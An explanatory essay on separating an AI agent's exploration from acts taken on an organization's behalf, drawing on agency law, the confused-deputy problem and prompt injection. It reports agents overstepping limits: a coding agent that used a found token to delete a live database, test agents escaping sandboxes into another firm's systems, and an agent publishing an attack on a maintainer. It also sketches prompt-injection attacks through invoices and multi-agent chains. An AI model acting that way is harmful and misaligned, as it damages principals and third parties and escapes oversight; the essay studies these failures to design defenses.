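# Separating an AI agent's free exploration from its acts on an organization's behalf

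## Two ways for an AI agent to act

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell for running commands, a web browser or a payment service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can decide and act for themselves, with little human supervision, in pursuit of complex goals. An agent can act in a disposable workspace or with authority an organization has given it, and the same model may do both in one afternoon. When it acts with that authority, its emails, payments and code changes count as the organization's own.

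Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, containing a tool's name and arguments. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another request or gives its final answer. The model's words alone therefore don't determine what it has done. If it requests a €9,400 payment to a steel merchant, the software could run the request against a copy of the books as a rehearsal or send it to the bank and make the payment.

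An effect is a change that outlasts the agent's step or that someone else can observe, such as a sent message or an altered record. Fetching a supplier's price list may look harmless because it changes nothing in the firm's own files, but it is an effect because the supplier can see the request in its web server's log. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. A sandbox is the technical boundary around a disposable workspace's files, processes and network connections that should keep the workspace's effects inside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with limits on the code a model may run and on its access to the outside world.

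### Access and authority

A firm might use an AI purchasing agent to pay its bills. The firm has €200,000 in the bank and owes about forty suppliers €260,000 over the next six weeks. Several suppliers offer a 2 percent discount for payment within ten days. The agent gets a copy of the ledger and tries out payment plans on it. Paying everyone at once would earn every discount but overdraw the account by tens of thousands of euros, so the agent discards that plan. Another plan delays the largest bill until customers' money arrives and still earns most of the discounts. The finance director accepts this plan, and the agent logs in to the bank and starts paying the real suppliers.

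An agent's access is what it is technically able to do, whether or not anyone meant it to, while its authority is what the principal has entitled it to do. Suppose the director has told the agent to pay approved invoices of up to €10,000 each, but the bank login works for any transfer the balance will cover. A €30,000 deposit to a new supplier is then outside the agent's authority but within its access if the balance covers it.

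*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines authority more exactly as the set of behaviors that the mandate and the chain of delegations allow. This set does not depend on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, so an agent does not gain authority by concluding that the deposit is surely fine.

In practice, the limits of a grant of authority are often unclear. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and points out that agents work from vague instructions, which leave them a good deal of discretion. An instruction such as "Sort out the steel invoices" sets no limit. Access has clearer limits, but they are frequently much too wide. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents or running agents under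 their own user accounts. Such an agent can do whatever the person can, and it is hard to show afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

### Four questions

In scratch mode, an agent works in a disposable workspace and in nobody's name, and the effects of its work should stay inside that workspace. In delegated mode, the agent works with authority that a principal has granted. The effects count as the principal's, and the principal answers for them. Four questions distinguish the two modes, and the answers here are for the purchasing agent.

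| | Scratch mode (copy of the ledger) | Delegated mode (real payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority does the agent use? | Nobody's | The firm's, within the director's limits |
| What persists? | Nothing, unless someone carries a result out | The transfer, the ledger entry, the notice to the supplier |
| Who can observe the effect? | People who can look into the workspace | The supplier, the bank, the auditors |
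| Who answers for it? | Nobody for the trial payments; the firm for keeping the workspace closed | The firm |

People sometimes describe an agent in scratch mode as acting for itself. The phrase is safe only if it means that the agent isn't exercising anyone's authority. Using it this way doesn't require assuming that the agent has interests or a self to act for.

An action that an agent takes in an organization's name is a delegated act, even if someone can undo it. If the purchasing agent orders ten tonnes of steel and cancels an hour later, the steel merchant has still received an order from the firm. Reversibility is a sound way to decide how much care a task needs, but it does not separate the two modes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts tasks by reversibility, with drafting an email or flagging a database entry in one group and sending the email,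 deleting the database or executing a trade in the other, and calls for stricter controls on the second group.

The agent's mode also doesn't depend on how closely people supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capability. An agent in delegated mode may need the director's approval for every transfer, or it may pay routine bills for months unsupervised. It may likewise do scratch work alone overnight, or with an accountant watching and suggesting plans.

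A commit is the step from one mode to the other, when staged work from a scratch workspace becomes a real effect in the principal's name. For the purchasing agent, this happens when the accepted plan becomes instructions to the bank.

### Mistaking a trial for the real thing

A copy of a ledger is useful because it looks like the real one, so the agent can be wrong about which one it is working in. Below, "the agent believes X" means that it reasons and makes choices as if X were true.

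| | It is a trial | It is real |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes it is a trial | Free search; a bad plan costs some computing time | **Dangerous:** the agent experiments with the firm's money |
| The agent believes it is real | **Dangerous:** the agent reports bills as paid that nobody has paid | Ordinary delegated work |

Mistaking the live bank connection for a dummy is worse than mistaking the copy of the ledger for the real one. In the first case, an agent might send an oversized transfer just to find out whether the system rejects it. In the second, no money moves. The agent's false report can lead to a late fee or annoy a supplier, but anyone who compares the ledger with the bank statement will find the error. The second mistake also makes the trial less useful, because an agent that thinks the money is real may avoid the risky plans the trial was meant to test. Even an agent that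 knows a payment is real can make it without authority.

Something close to the worse mismatch happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relies largely on the founder's account of the incident. A coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. After running into a problem with its credentials, the agent found a token, a string of code that works as a digital key, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a chunk of cloud storage that turned out to hold the live database. The deletion also erased the backups. Railway, the company hosting the data, later said it had restored everything.

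According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". This is weak evidence of what the model assumed at the time, because a model asked for an explanation will usually produce a fluent one whatever happened. The circumstances are better evidence. The agent was working on a test task, the key it could reach gave access to live systems, and, by the founder's account, Railway's setup required no confirmation.

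### Why an organization would want both

An agent that is exploring needs to be free to fail. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe software agents that try several candidate fixes at once and keep only the one that passes the tests. Each attempt edits files, installs packages and starts programs, so each needs its own isolated copy of the workspace, and failed attempts must leave no side effects. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) considers agents that explore on separate branches of a database, much as the purchasing agent does on copies of its ledger, and notes that some search methods need hundreds or thousands of trial states. In a 1,000-step experiment, the database service Neon completed 3 percent of the steps because of its limit on simultaneous branches, and another system, DoltgreSQL, completed 17 percent before a two-hour timeout. An organization therefore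 can't assume that it can quickly make enough disposable copies, and when they run short, the convenient alternative is to let the agent try things on live data.

Someone must be answerable for a delegated act. A supplier who receives an order wants to know that the firm will stand by it, and a bank wants to know whose instruction it is following. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, is voluntary, but that organizations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It is less settled how an agent should show a bank or a supplier that it is authorized to act. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public about this and about how to handle delegation when one party acts "on behalf of" another.

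These two needs conflict inside a single process. Nobody at the firm can take responsibility for four hundred trial payments, and nobody has to as long as they stay on the copy. If trial and real payments share a login and a log, the director must either check all of them, which ends the exploring, or answer for payments that no one has checked.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, made a more general version of this argument in *The Open Agency Model* in 2023. Drexler starts from the observation that generative models produce many different outputs and that people discard most of them. Planning for a large task can work the same way. Models propose diverse plans, and separate critics help people choose among them. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler accepts that a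 single agent that both plans and acts may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as playing a board game. For tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, Drexler argues against merging exploratory planning, decision-making, execution, reporting and auditing in one opaque process, because of how the work and accountability for it are structured. Drexler argues that merging them would have serious drawbacks and would only appear to make things simpler.

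The argument concerns roles, and Drexler says explicitly that it does not dictate which systems fill them. One very capable model could in principle take every role. The firm can therefore keep its purchasing agent's planning and paying apart without buying two different models, as long as the planning role ends in a plan that someone else can read and the paying role starts from that plan.

Readers who replied to Drexler's essay doubted that the arrangement would be fast or cheap enough to compete with a single agent. One supporter estimated that running it would take 10 to 20 times the hardware, and thought this worthwhile wherever the user is accountable for bad outcomes. Another objection was that parts which are each mostly well behaved can still add up to a badly behaved whole, for instance if all of them push for a larger budget. The essay doesn't answer this objection in detail. It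 also relied on the fact that language models of the time were not agents and did not seek goals, so a planner could do fairly little on its own. Models that write plans today can also call tools, so keeping the roles separate now depends on giving them separate access. Otherwise, a planner that has the bank login can make a payment without going through the critics.

Some developers split the roles for reasons unrelated to safety. *Iteris* (2026), which presents an AI system for research in computational mathematics, separates its exploration agent from its planning agent because a planner tends to keep refining whatever route already looks natural. The explorer runs what the paper calls "aggressive probes" and recommends a direction, but it does not set the official list of tasks. The planner may adopt, change or reject the recommendation. Much the same division seems to serve both better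 search and clearer accountability, which makes it easier to persuade an organization that cares mainly about search to adopt it.

### Two ways to fail

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, a November article for the technology site VentureBeat, used two incidents from that summer to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a containment failure, an agent gets through a boundary that should have held it. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had done this, getting past the controls isolating them and breaking into another company's systems. In an authority failure, an agent stays within its boundaries but uses access it was given to do something it was not entitled to do. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people over an internet connection their testers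 had opened on purpose.

A containment failure would occur if the purchasing agent found a flaw in the sandbox around the copied ledger and reached the bank through it. Paying the €30,000 deposit through a login that allows any transfer would be an authority failure. The firm can address the first by fixing the flaw and building a stronger sandbox, but that would not prevent the second, because the login is meant for paying suppliers. Better identification would not help much either, because the bank can know exactly which agent sent the €30,000 without knowing whether the director allowed it. Bhushan, who designs access systems for companies, distinguishes identity, which establishes who the agent is, from delegation, which explains why it may take this particular action now.

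The line between the two kinds of failure is less clear when an agent finds a credential. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file it could read, and the hosting company's system accepted it. Because the agent didn't have to break in, the case belongs with the authority failures. But nobody had given the agent that token for its task, and using it took the agent outside the test environment, just as exploiting a flaw in the sandbox would have. The same accident could happen at a firm that copies its whole accounting folder into the scratch workspace with the bank password still in a settings file.

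## What makes an act the organization's act

If the purchasing agent pays the €30,000 deposit, the new supplier sees a transfer from the firm and starts cutting steel, unaware of the director's €10,000 limit. Courts have long faced the same problem with clerks and sales staff who exceeded their instructions. Their rulings form the common law of agency, which determines when one person's acts count as another's. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the US version in its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute's restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them.

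Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts for a principal. Below, "representative" means that person and "agent" means the software. An agency relationship arises when a principal shows that it wants a representative to act on its behalf and under its control, and the representative agrees. An act can then become the principal's on several legal grounds, and a firm that is not liable on one may still be liable on another.

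### Actual authority

A representative has actual authority for an act when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This authority also covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands over $5 for a cup of coffee. If the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the shop's account, the purchase is probably outside their actual authority.

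The casebook's main illustration is *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009). Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, at her direction. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers without discussing them with her. They included an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court, which stated at the top that signing it was not a condition of admission. Koricic later sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to enforce the agreement. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not the optional arbitration agreement.

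When the purchasing agent pays an approved invoice of €9,400, it does what the director asked, and paying the bank's transfer fee is incidental to that. The €30,000 deposit is neither something the director asked for nor incidental to it. The same is true of ticking an optional box on a supplier's payment page that commits the firm to a year of deliveries, which closely resembles what Koricic did. The question doesn't arise for trial payments on the copied ledger, because actual authority concerns actions with legal consequences for the principal.

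The test depends on what the representative believed, which makes it difficult to apply to a program. But the Restatement already judges that belief by how a reasonable person in the same position would have read the instruction, and a court could apply that standard to software without deciding what the software believed.

### Apparent authority

Suppliers can't see the director's instructions, so the law has a separate test for outsiders. A representative has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the representative may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) contrasts this with actual authority, which depends on the representative's own reasonable belief.

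The standard English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). The board of a property company knowingly let one of its directors act as managing director, although it had never appointed him. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board had allowed him to appear to be its managing director.

A representative can't make an act the organization's just by claiming to have authority. Under *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western United States), apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The outsider must also have reasonably relied on the organization's conduct and been harmed as a result.

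Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered from one steel merchant every month for a year, always from the same company address, and the firm has paid every bill. The agent then tries out order sizes in what it takes to be a test copy of the mail system. The system is live, and the merchant receives an order for ten tonnes that nobody at the firm wanted. The year of paid bills gives the merchant reason to believe that messages from that address come from the firm. If the merchant cuts the steel, the firm may well have to pay for it, because the test depends on what the firm led the merchant to believe, and only people inside the firm knew that this was a trial.

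The result would be different if the order came from a free webmail account and the merchant had never dealt with the firm, because the merchant would have no evidence beyond the message itself that the agent had authority to order for the firm. A subject line reading "TEST, NOT AN ORDER" would also make the merchant's belief unreasonable. Switching the agent off does not end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe in it, so the firm has to tell its suppliers that the agent no longer acts for it. Under a related rule, estoppel, even someone who never presented the agent as theirs can be liable if they carelessly caused such a belief, or knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it.

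### Ratification

A principal can also adopt an act after it happens. DeMott, lead drafter of the 2006 Restatement, describes this in *Ratification* as a one-sided expression of assent to an earlier unauthorized act, which then binds the principal as if it had been authorized from the start. Ratification is the closest the law comes to letting a principal approve an experiment after seeing the results. If the agent pays the deposit without authority and the price of steel then rises, the director can decide to keep the deal.

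The director's approval counts only if it is specific and given with knowledge of all the material facts. DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled a client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that the state bar keeps for such cases, and the other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that it could not clearly call this ratification without further investigation of the facts. By the same reasoning, a director who clicks "approve all" on a log of 400 overnight actions has probably ratified very little. Keeping the steel would be better evidence of consent, since courts can infer consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit.

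DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves before deciding. A firm could abuse this by letting its agent place speculative orders with real suppliers and honoring only the ones that turned out well, thereby experimenting at the suppliers' expense. Legal systems limit this in different ways. US law lets the supplier withdraw at any time before the firm ratifies, but English law does not. German law lets the supplier demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Most systems also stop a principal from ratifying only the attractive parts of a deal.

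Ratification also requires an act to ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a marketing company sent an unauthorized advertising text, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court refused to treat the text as theirs because the sender had neither acted as their agent nor claimed to. An order that the purchasing agent drafts inside a closed workspace is even less ratifiable, because no supplier has received it. The director's approval of that draft authorizes a future act rather than ratifying a past one. An organization that wants to approve experiments safely should therefore approve them before anything leaves the workspace.

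### Detours and frolics

Outside contracts, an employer is liable when an employee injures someone or commits another wrong while acting within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside that scope when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

The classic case is *Joel v Morison*, from 1834. Morison's driver took a horse and cart out of his way to visit a friend and knocked down Joel, who was crossing Bishopsgate in London. The judge, Baron Parke, explained that a master is liable if the driver goes out of his way while on the master's business, even against implied orders, but not if the driver is "going on a frolic of his own". Lawyers still call the smaller departure a detour and the larger one a frolic.

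Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells a steel merchant's other customers that the merchant is about to go bankrupt, in order to push the price down. The director would be appalled, but the lie serves the firm's purchasing, so a human buyer who told it would be on a detour. A frolic is harder to define for software, which has no personal errands. The best example may be an agent that follows instructions a stranger has hidden in an invoice, since its conduct then serves the stranger. Even then, the supplier who loses money could argue that the firm was careless to let the same agent read invoices and use the bank login.

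### Whether software can be an agent in law

Kleinberger (2011), in a student text on agency law, holds that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it works as an intermediary. The Restatement's terms support this. A representative must be a person and must consent to the relationship. Representatives also owe the principal duties to be loyal, stay within their authority and obey lawful instructions. Software can't consent to the relationship or agree to these duties, and it has no money to pay damages if it breaches them.

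One reply is that the software doesn't need to be an agent, because it is a tool. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes a statement from agency law that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The purchasing agent's order is then the firm's order, just as a letter from the firm's printer is the firm's letter, and the firm has the money to pay for any harm. This answers the outsider's worry well, but it takes a defense away from the firm. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the firm could no longer defend itself by showing that its agent had gone beyond the €10,000 limit. It would have to argue that the order was a mistake and that the supplier should have noticed.

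Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly to software. They then ask which engineering methods would meet that specification. The software's lack of consent is not an obstacle on this approach, because the developer has to build software that behaves as a dutiful representative would, and the software itself doesn't have to take on a duty.

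Desai and Riedl rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that a company's server accepts from other people's software. A server can refuse a request that a human representative would merely have been told not to make, and they regard this control as arguably stronger than legal discipline. They also find that computer science's account of agents omits the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties when training models to follow human values. They want agents to explain themselves so that users can stop an action beforehand or correct mistakes afterwards.

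Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is less hopeful about the older remedies. Kolt combines agency law with the economic theory of delegation and considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt identifies three familiar problems with such an arrangement:

- **Information asymmetry:** the agent has seen every listing and message, while the user may see only a bank balance.
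- **Discretion:** the instruction doesn't settle which methods are acceptable or when the agent should check back.
- **Loyalty:** the agent may serve interests other than the user's, for example by favoring a marketplace that its developer owns.

Principals usually manage human representatives by rewarding good results, monitoring the work and enforcing penalties. Kolt argues that these methods might not work on AI agents, which make decisions people can't interpret and work at a speed and scale people can't match. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make these agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

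The disagreement is mostly about how much a server can check. A bank's API can reject every transfer above €10,000, so Desai and Riedl are right about limits that someone can write as a rule. But it can't check whether the agent chose a supplier for the firm's benefit or for someone else's, so Kolt's doubts still hold for discretion and loyalty.

### What courts have decided so far

The best-known early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay because it had been careless about information on its own website. The ruling therefore didn't depend on treating the chatbot as the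 airline's representative. Some firms accept the cost voluntarily. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honored the prices that faulty AI software had given customers.

The recent case *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent into someone else's computer system. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's password-protected account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case goes on, on 9 March 2026. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorization, regardless of what users had permitted.

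The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Its reasoning depended on where the software ran. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026), the court says Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

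Retail Insight Network reports that the court confined its decision to the facts on record and set no broader rule for AI agents. The decision may not be final, since Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). If the purchasing agent runs on the firm's own computers and logs in to a merchant's customer portal, the ruling suggests that the firm is the one entering the portal. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, who enters the portal is still an open question.

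Wu, in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that where an agent runs is a poor test, because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent follows its user's directions would presumptively inherit the user's authorization to enter a site. The presumption would fail if the provider used the session for its own ends, much as an employee on a frolic stops acting for the employer. Wu also draws on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who ran a license plate search for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and had only broken a rule about the purpose of searches. Wu reasons that a user who may enter a site likewise doesn't lose that right by choosing a tool the site's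 operator dislikes.

The proposal is hard to apply because the site never sees what the user asked for. Wu answers that the site's servers do receive the provider's requests, and that the parties can obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit. That seems too optimistic for everyday use. To the site, a price check for a customer can look identical to one for the provider's own database, which is a reason to attach proof of delegation to each request. The proposal also settles only whether the agent may enter the site. Whether a purchase binds the user still depends on the authority tests.

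### An act with no evident principal

All of these rules work only if someone can find the principal. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) notes that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post attacking him.

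Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the agent's post as a 1,100-word rant meant to shame him into accepting its code. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and it had set this task aside for beginners. The agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of unbroken activity, according to records Shambaugh collected, and for days nobody claimed responsibility for it.

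The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. When it reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without such direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He was a participant in the events, and he had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub.

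If the operator's account is true, a court could find plenty of grounds for attributing the attack to the operator. Telling an agent to respond without asking is a very broad grant of authority, though the agent's instruction file also included a rule against obnoxious behavior. The attack was an attempt to get the code accepted, which was the agent's job, so it looks more like a detour than a frolic. Ratification is doubtful because, although the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, the operator also told it to "act more professional".

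Shambaugh can't rely on apparent authority, because no known person or organization had presented the agent as theirs. The virtual machine protected the operator's personal data, but the agent's accounts let it publish to the whole internet. The agent therefore had much of the reach of delegated mode, and for days nobody took responsibility for what it did. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce this.

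## The confused deputy and ambient authority

Programmers faced the problem of determining on whose behalf a program is acting long before AI agents existed. A program that serves several parties can use the access it holds for one to carry out another's request. A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its own access for someone who lacks that access.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

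Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In about 1977, Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The company kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX.

1. Tymshare's programmers wanted to know which language features customers used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
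2. To let it do this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory.
3. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes in their code.
4. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A customer learned its name and entered it as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

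Checking the compiler's identity could not have prevented this, because the operating system had identified the compiler correctly and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX.

Checking the file name would not have worked well either. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. A rule against BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have had to extend it whenever they added another. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler its license. Nobody could have noticed the problem without examining every case where the compiler wrote a file.

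Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It was meant to use the company's right when writing statistics and the customer's right when writing debugging output, but it could not specify which right a request to the operating system relied on.

Tymshare then added a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler request a file using only the customer's rights. A request to open BILL would then correctly fail. But the fix did not generalize, because some programs soon needed more than two hats and some rights covered things other than files. The experience convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and permit operations on it.

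### Access that nobody selects

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". "Authority" here means access, whether or not anyone is entitled to it. A program with ambient authority has access because of the user it runs as, and can use that access without specifying which grant it relies on. Hardy's article does not use the phrase, but designers of capability systems were debating it on a mailing list by late 2002.

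Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone judged worthy. On Unix, a program requests a file by name, without presenting a credential, and either gets the file or doesn't. The purchasing agent's bank session is similar once the agent has logged in. Each transfer request contains a payee and an amount, but nothing that shows whether it belongs to a trial or to the plan the director accepted.

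If the compiler had needed keys, it could have held one for its own records and accepted another from the customer for debugging output. Keys make confusion avoidable but not impossible, because a program that tries every key it has until one works can still use the wrong one. The PocketOS agent did something close to this when it used a token from an unrelated file.

Researchers have since applied the term to AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses it for delegation without set limits, which leaves an agent with access it can reuse across tasks.

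### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the confused deputy problem as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of all permitted pairs, so that (a, b) is in R if a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent's action accesses a target and

- (user, target) ∉ R: the user who started the task may not access the target;
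- (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent may access it.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own access when it should use the employee's. Hardy's case has the same structure, with the customer as the user, the compiler as the agent and BILL as the target.

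Taken literally, however, the condition is too broad. Customers presumably had no right to write to STAT either, so the compiler met the condition every time it recorded statistics, even though Tymshare wanted it to record them. The two writes differ in purpose, which a list of permitted pairs doesn't include. Siu and colleagues add the purpose in words by saying that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions.

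The condition must also change to cover confusion between modes. The finance director is allowed to use the firm's bank account, so a trial payment that reaches the bank does not count as an attack by the director. In this case, the task lacks access. If we replace the user with "trial planning", the condition describes the danger well. Trial planning is not allowed to touch the bank, but the agent can, and it sends the payment.

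### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler received the file name in a fixed place and treated it only as a file name. A language model receives the director's instructions, a supplier's invoice and the results of its own tool calls as text in a single context, which it uses to choose its next step. An agent can therefore treat text in the material it reads, such as a sentence in the invoice, as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

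Prompt injection can mislead an agent about whether it is exploring or acting on the organization's behalf. An invoice might contain the sentence "Payments on this connection are simulated", and an agent that believed it would start experimenting with real money. A file in the scratch workspace might contain a false claim that the director has approved the plan, and an agent that also has the bank login could then start making payments. The attacker doesn't need to ask for anything that looks like theft in either case.

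Instructions in outside material can be legitimate. Siu and colleagues note that a user who tells an agent to follow an online recipe wants it to obey "bake at 350°F". They therefore define indirect prompt injection as an instruction in outside material that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task.

One of the paper's own examples exposes a gap in this definition. While ordering ingredients, a cooking agent reads an instruction on a recipe website to use a particular payment method. The paper calls this a security violation even though the purchase serves the task. But its combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so the instruction passes that check. A forged invoice with new bank details would exploit the same gap, because paying invoices is the purchasing agent's job.

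A language model's behavior is also probabilistic, so the same injected text may work on one attempt and not on the next. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87 percent.

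The request may also pass through several agents, each with its own access. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical task involving an inbox full of invoices:

1. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that plans a task and hands parts of it to other agents, to summarize the invoices.
2. The orchestrator reads a message containing untrusted text.
3. The text asks for a further action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
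4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the limit that the task was only to read.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can verify who called it, but it cannot tell that text in an email caused the orchestrator to exceed what the user had delegated.

This is an authority failure, because no agent breaks through a boundary. It becomes possible at the fourth step, when a reading task turns into a payment task and the request doesn't record the change. Proposals to send a signed record with each request aim to preserve that information.

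In this example, the agent is entitled to read the inbox but not to obey instructions it finds there. Surapani and colleagues argue that the damage from an injection depends on the access available when it succeeds and has little to do with how clever the text is. A crude injection can therefore do much more harm through an agent that can move money than a brilliant one can through an agent that can only write a summary.

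### What agent software checks by default

Developers often build agents with frameworks, libraries of ready-made code that pass a model's tool calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company's services. Mellafe Zuvic looked at whether each one checks the specific values in a tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

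None of the three did so by default. All of them let a developer choose an agent's tools, which the paper calls "capability gating" (unrelated to capability tokens). LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. They may check that the values have the right form, but an attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's. Stripe's toolkit adds keys with restricted permissions and a list of allowed actions, then forwards the amount and customer the model chose. Developers can add human approval or other checks. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

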